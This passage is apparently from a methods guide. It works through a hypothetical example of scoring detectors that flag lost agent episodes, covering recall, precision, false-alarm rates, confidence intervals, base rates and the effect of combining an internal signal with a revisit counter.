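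The results should include one AUROC for lost against successful episodes and another for lost against wrong-goal episodes.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. An internal detector monitors 100 episodes and raises the following alarms:

| Kind of episode | Episodes | Alarms | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Wrong goal | 40 | 10 | 25% |
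| Lost | 20 | 15 | 75% |

The detector catches 15 of the 20 lost episodes, a recall of 75 per cent. It wrongly flags 14 of the other 80, a false alarm rate of 17.5 per cent. Of its 29 alarms, 15 are correct, so its precision is about 52 per cent.

The detector flags wrong-goal episodes two and a half times as often as successes, a difference that the overall false alarm rate does not show. If the operator wanted an alarm for any kind of failure, the 10 alarms on wrong-goal episodes would be correct. Precision would then rise to 86 per cent, but recall would fall to 42 per cent because the detector misses most wrong-goal episodes.

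With only 20 lost episodes, the recall is also uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 91 per cent. With 200 lost episodes and the same recall, the interval would run from about 68 to 81 per cent.

Precision would be lower in normal use if lost episodes are rarer there. At the same rates, 940 successes, 40 wrong-goal episodes and 20 lost ones would produce 119 alarms, only 15 of them (13 per cent) for lost agents.

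Now add a revisit counter that flags 2 successes, 2 wrong-goal episodes and 14 lost ones in the original 100. Suppose both detectors flag the same 11 lost episodes and one of the wrong-goal episodes, but none of the same successes. The operator could respond to either alarm or wait for both:

| Rule | Lost episodes caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal alarm alone | 15 | 14 | 75% | 52% |
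| Revisit counter alone | 14 | 4 | 70% | 78% |
| Either alarm | 18 | 17 | 90% | 51% |
| Both alarms | 11 | 1 | 55% | 92% |

Responding to either alarm makes sense if missing a failure has serious consequences and checking takes little effort, for instance if the operator only has to glance at a video. Waiting for both is better if each alarm stops the agent. Adding the internal signal to the revisit counter catches four more lost episodes but raises 13 more false alarms. The internal signal may also give an earlier warning in the 11 episodes that both detectors flag, which the evaluator can check by comparing the alarm times.
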